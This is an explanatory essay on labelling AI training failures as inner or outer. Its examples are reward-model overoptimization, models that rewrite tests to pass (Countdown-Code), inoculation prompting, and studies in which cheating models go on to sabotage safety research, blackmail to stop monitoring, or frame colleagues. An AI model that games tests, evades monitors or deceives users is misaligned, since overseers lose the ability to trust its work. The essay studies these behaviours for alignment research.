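Developers can ask raters how they would have judged, as a reader of Shah's essay objected, but the reply depends on how the developers ask. The analyst therefore has to choose a counterfactual, an assumption about the conditions under which the raters would have judged.

Suppose that raters score a chatbot's answers, and that a rater who reads an answer of $x$ hundred words to the end gives it

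$$h(x) = 4x - x^2$$

points. The score rises to 4 points at 200 words and falls to 0 at 400, because long answers bury the useful part. A rushed rater reads the first 150 words and scores only those. In training, every answer has between 50 and 150 words, so the rested rater and the rushed one give identical scores. After deployment, the chatbot starts writing 400-word answers. The rested rater gives them 0 points, which makes the failure inner on the written-rule test. The rushed rater gives them 3.75, as much as the best answer in training, which makes it outer.

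This is the same ambiguity as between the coin rule and the corner rule, except that there is no code that shows which rule the designers used. Each rater has a definite opinion about the long answers, but nothing in the training history determines which rater to ask.

A rater may also be misinformed. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that learns to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always meets friends in restaurants. During the pandemic she asks for a video call, but the system, which has learned to book restaurants, falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease, and she agrees to go to one. The system did well by its objective if we count the approval she gave, but badly if we count what she would have said had she known the truth. Most people would choose the informed judgement, even though she never made it.

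Shah suggests that for formally defined tasks, one could replace actual people with an ideal standard, such as whether the feedback caught every problem that somebody could have demonstrated to an efficient checker. Another reader of his essay concluded instead that if the scoring function has no definite value in the new situation, the designers failed to specify it, so the failure is closer to an outer one. This view gives a way to classify the failure, but it makes almost every failure under human feedback outer, much as Wentworth's original definition does.

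Developers can also set a rating procedure in advance, with a time limit and rules about what raters may look up. This makes the label definite without changing the system.

### A reward model has unseen situations of its own

Reinforcement learning generates far more answers than people can rate, so developers train a reward model on a limited number of human judgements and use it to score the rest. In Shah and colleagues' pull-request story, programmers compare pairs of pull requests, and the system trains against a reward model built from those comparisons.

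*Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* points out that this arrangement can fail even if the human judgements are perfect and the policy contains no misaligned inner optimizer. The reward model is wrong about some cases outside its training data, and the policy may find and exploit them.

The rested raters from the previous example show how this can happen:

1. They score many answers with lengths spread evenly between 50 and 150 words, and every score is correct.
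2. The developers fit a reward model to the scores. To keep the arithmetic simple, let it be a straight line. The line with the smallest squared error is $\hat r(x) = 2x + 0.92$, and for the answers that the raters scored, it is never off by more than 0.17 points.
3. Reinforcement learning begins. The policy now gets its rewards from $\hat r$, which pays 2 more points for every extra hundred words, so its answers grow longer.
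4. Past 150 words, the policy is writing answers of a length that no rater has seen. Past 200 words, the raters would like each longer answer less, but the reward keeps rising.

| Length of answer | Reward model's score | Score the raters would give |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 2.92 | 3.00 |
| 150 words | 3.92 | 3.75 |
| 200 words | 4.92 | 4.00 |
| 300 words | 6.92 | 3.00 |
| 400 words | 8.92 | 0.00 |

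The reward model was not trained on 400-word answers, so the raters' low opinion of long answers had no effect on it. It gave the policy 8.92 points for a 400-word answer during the policy's training, and this had a large effect on the policy. The reward model's failure to generalize is therefore a misspecified reward for the policy, and whether the failure counts as inner or outer depends on which network the analyst looks at.

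| View | Policy, trained on the reward model | Reward model, trained on the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Objective covers every situation | outer | inner |
| Training distribution is part of the objective | outer | outer |
| Feedback given in training | outer | inner |

Someone who treats the whole pipeline as one system trained on human judgement will probably say that the system received good feedback and generalized badly, while someone who looks only at the reinforcement learning stage will say that the reward was wrong.

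Having people rate the new answers may not be enough to fix this. Suppose the developers add as many ratings of 400-word answers as they had ratings originally, and fit a new line. The new line falls by about 0.92 points per hundred words and gives its highest score, 3.75, to an empty answer, so the policy would shrink its answers to nothing. A reward model that could represent a curve would recover $4x - x^2$ from exact scores and stop the drift, so the reward model's inductive bias matters as much as its data.

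### A reward whose errors can be counted

When human judgement is the true objective, measuring how far a policy has drifted requires a lot of human evaluation. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task where a computer can check both the reward used in training and the one the designers want. The model must combine a set of numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it has access to the file that tests its answer. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the arithmetic is right. A model can earn the proxy reward without the true one by rewriting the test or changing the target. The proxy is a program, not a learned reward model, but the gap between the two rewards is the same kind as in the table of answer lengths.

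Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models on the proxy reward, and only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, o4-mini, before the same reinforcement learning. They kept only examples that passed the test, a common way to clean data, but in about 1.2 percent of these o4-mini had cheated when it couldn't find a solution. With this fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B both ended up cheating more than 96 percent of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B still almost never cheated.

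The share of cheating examples also mattered. In sets of 2,000 examples, Khalifa and colleagues replaced honest solutions with cheating ones until 5, 10 or 20 percent were cheating. The small model Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19 percent cheating with the smallest share and at roughly half with the two larger ones. Llama 3.2 3B reached about 80 percent with every share, but took longer when there were fewer cheating examples.

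The cheating counts as an outer failure on all three views, because the proxy reward reinforced it. Yet six of the eight original models stayed honest under the same faulty reward. If we count only reinforcement learning as training, the cheating Qwen2.5-7B differs from the honest one in the bias it started with. If we also count the fine-tuning, the difference is a few bad examples that the proxy reward had let through.

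### The shoplifting answer

Shah and colleagues could not classify InstructGPT's answer to a question about how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. OpenAI had trained the model on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice. GPT-3, the model it was built from, had only continued the prompt with more questions.

Shah and colleagues at first thought this might be goal misgeneralization. If the raters had mostly seen harmless questions, "give an informative answer" would have earned the same rewards as "give an informative answer unless it would do harm". The shoplifting question would then distinguish the two goals, like a coin in the middle of a level.

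But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness during training. The raters may have seen similar questions and preferred the harmful answers, in which case the model learned the behavior they rewarded. One of the InstructGPT researchers guessed that the rewards on such questions were noisy, with some raters preferring the harmful answer and others not.

The noise makes the label hard to assign even for someone with all the records. Reward models usually learn from comparisons, on the assumption that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

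$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores the reward model gives them. If a share $p$ of raters prefers the harmful answer to a refusal, the best-fitting difference in scores is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. With 60 percent, the harmful answer scores 0.41 points higher, and with 40 percent it scores 0.41 points lower. So a small change in who rated the answers would reverse the reward.

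If 60 percent of the ratings favour the harmful answer, the reward favours it too, and the failure is outer on Wentworth's original definition. If only 40 percent do, a policy that refuses earns more reward, so giving the advice is an optimization failure and counts as inner. The feedback test is inconclusive in both cases because some of the feedback was good and some was bad. If the raters never saw such a question, the failure is inner under the feedback test. The written-rule test then requires a counterfactual. The most obvious one is how raters following OpenAI's instructions would have judged the answer, and that might well make the failure outer.

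### Correct answers, suspicious reasoning

More recent experiments control the training answers and change only what surrounds them. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* describes an attempt to teach a model to cheat by training it only on honest answers. The model had to write short programs from prompts that included a few test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by making an exception for the wrong case.

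The experimenters gave GPT-4o-mini a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request) that urged it to pass the tests even by special-casing. It cheated 28 percent of the time. They sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, removed any remaining cheats and checked the result by hand, finding two or three cheats that an automatic judge had missed. This left 146 examples. They then trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples, using a prompt without the encouragement to cheat.

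On new problems of the same kind, the resulting model cheated significantly more often than before training. A model trained on the same answers with the original prompt left in cheated less.

The likely explanation is the reasoning that came before the answers. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the tests, 32 percent included a stated intention to pass them, and 20 percent included a remark that a test was wrong. GPT-4o-mini already gave honest final answers most of the time, so one participant in the discussion suggested that training had little to change in the answers and mainly changed the reasoning. This fits the results for other models, where the same data increased cheating in GPT-4o but decreased it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated a great deal before training. In every model, removing the encouragement led to more cheating than leaving it in. Several participants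 pointed out that training on the answers without the reasoning would test the explanation directly.

Turner, who supervised the project, thinks the result supports his comparison of reward to a chisel, because training reinforced thoughts about cheating along with honest answers. Others in the discussion replied that researchers had long worried about systems that earn reward for the wrong reasons.

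This failure seems to count as inner on all three views. The rule against cheating was right everywhere, every final answer in training was right, and a model that matched its training data perfectly would not cheat. The failure would count as outer only under the stricter standard of good feedback, which also covers reasons. But it is a strange inner failure, because the test problems came from the same distribution as the training problems. The post argues that this is not goal misgeneralization, because the training data were not underspecified relative to the test. In CoinRun, the designers could add levels with the coin elsewhere, but here training is not missing any situation.

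### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Changing the prompt can also have the opposite effect. In October 2025, two groups published papers on inoculation prompting, in which developers leave bad training answers unchanged and add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour. They remove the instruction when they use the model.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried it in four settings:

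| Training data | Unwanted habit | Label under the feedback test |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that pass one visible test by hard-coding the result | Cheating on tests | outer |
| Restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambiance goes with a high rating | Rating by ambiance | inner |
| Maths problems in which the user's proposed answer is always right | Agreeing with users who are wrong | inner |
| Toxic but persuasive replies from an online debating forum | Toxicity | outer |

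The middle two resemble CoinRun, because the training answers are right but a regularity in the data hides the difference between the intended habit and the proxy. In the other two, the training answers are bad. Inoculation reduced the unwanted habit in all four, so in these cases developers can't tell from the label whether the repair will work.

In the programming task, two of four inoculation prompts produced a model that solved more problems correctly than the untrained one, even though every training example was a cheat. Instructions on unrelated matters, such as avoiding a certain programming language, did much worse. In the maths task, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked, but telling it to "respond" that way worked much less well.

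A later paper, *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, reports less encouraging results on the maths task. When the task was rebuilt to prevent shortcuts, inoculated models rarely both rejected the user's mistake and gave the right answer, so suppressing the habit of agreeing had not taught them to correct people.

In a separate paper with the same main title, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were half in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered other questions in Spanish about 60 percent of the time. When they kept the same mix of answers but added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish half only, the model reliably answered in French.

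They suggest that an instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model as a whole. A simplified model shows how this could work. Let $z$ be a weight that makes a trait more likely under any prompt, and $c$ the extra push from the instruction, so that the trait appears with probability $\sigma(z+c) = 1/(1+e^{-(z+c)})$. If a share $f$ of the training answers shows the trait, the average gradient for $z$ is

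$$f - \sigma(z + c)$$

If $z = -3$, the trait has a probability of about 5 percent without an instruction, and the gradient is 0.95 when every training answer shows the trait. An instruction with $c = 6$ raises the probability to 95 percent and reduces the gradient to 0.05. If only half the answers show the trait, the gradient is 0.45 without the instruction and −0.45 with it, so training with the instruction makes the trait less likely.

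The negative case fits an explanation from someone who had worked on the project, commenting on a post also called *Inoculation prompting*. The original theory was that the instruction made cheating a form of obedience, so the model would stay obedient. The commenter had come to think that the instruction makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training doesn't strengthen its tendency to cheat. Wichers and colleagues also found that instructions that elicited more of the bad behaviour before training tended to inoculate better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested. In the fifth case, the model didn't follow instructions and the method of choosing prompts failed.

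### Permission to cheat

These experiments used fixed answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, so changing the prompt can also change which situations it visits. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat in Anthropic's coding environments went on to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety research, and that inoculation prompting prevented the cheating from leading to these other behaviors.

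Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect in an open environment. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. The model could earn the reward by hard-coding the expected results or by making the program exit before the tests ran, and the prompt hinted at both tricks. In some runs, the prompt added that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model cheated in about 100 percent of its answers by the end of training.

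They then measured misbehaviour elsewhere as the average of ten scores. Eight came from simulated conversations, one from a test of whether the model would blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system, and one from a test of whether it would frame a colleague. Models trained without the permission became clearly more misaligned as they learned to cheat, while models trained with it scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

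Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission earlier. They fine-tuned the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws, then ran the same reinforcement learning without the permission in the prompt. The model spoke well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning, but still became misaligned. Its scores were between 0.37 and 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across the five runs without documents or permission. Other documents, which linked reward hacking to a preference for judging actions by their consequences, steered the model in the intended direction. Jose and Stastny conclude that at this scale, documents can create an association but not easily override one the model already has. They tested only one model and one environment.

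The reward scheme was the same in all these runs and rewarded cheating, so the cheating is an outer failure. Framing a colleague is harder to label because the reward comes from programming tests, which don't score it, so there is no reward value to apply the written-rule test to. Under the feedback test it is outer, because the model had been rewarded for cheating. It is also outer under Wentworth's original definition, because a model that cheats on tests and frames colleagues gets as much reward in training as one that only cheats.

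A model that cheats after being told it may is doing what its instructions allow, so the same scores are arguably correct. Wichers and colleagues describe their method in these terms, as changing the instructions to fit the feedback when the feedback is hard to improve. On Wentworth's definition, however, the objective is still outer misaligned, since a model that frames colleagues would still get full marks. The objective is therefore classified the same way with or without the permission, even though adding the permission is what made the model behave well.

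It is unclear how general this is. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation cut misaligned answers from about 7 percent to 0.3 percent or less in three small models. Results in reinforcement learning are mixed. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the Anthropic experiment with open models. The models cheated consistently but became misaligned only in some runs and some tests. The prompt that asked for cheating led to the most misalignment on average, the opposite of Anthropic's result. Golechha and colleagues agreed with a reader that low rates and wide error bars made it hard to draw conclusions about inoculation.

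### Behaviour tied to the prompt

Inoculation depends on training differing from use, since the model must not carry over what it learned under the instruction. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes it as cutting the link between behaviour in deployment and the faulty part of the training rewards. Inoculation deliberately leaves the kind of gap in the training distribution that causes trouble in CoinRun.

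Some of the benefit of inoculation prompting may come simply from the difference between the prompts used in training and those used later. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that training with any fixed prompt, even an arbitrary one, can keep a trait from appearing when that prompt is absent, an effect they call conditionalization. It can suppress good traits along with bad ones, so a model may seem to have lost a bad trait when it has only learned to behave differently without the prompt. Varying the instruction's wording across examples reduced the effect and brought the good traits back, but it also brought back more of the bad ones.

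The bad behaviour can also return without the exact instruction. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Including that prompt nearly eliminated the broad misalignment that such training usually causes, but they noticed that a prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still bring it out. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found misaligned answers from models trained this way even under harmless system prompts.

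Under the feedback test, whether this failure is outer or inner depends on one line of the training prompt. Without the line about a malicious assistant, the model learned to give insecure code to people who had asked for ordinary help. That is bad feedback, so any misalignment that follows is outer. With the line, each training answer is what a malicious assistant would write, so the feedback fits the instruction. If the model later behaves maliciously under a harmless prompt, the failure is inner because the model has generalized badly from good feedback.
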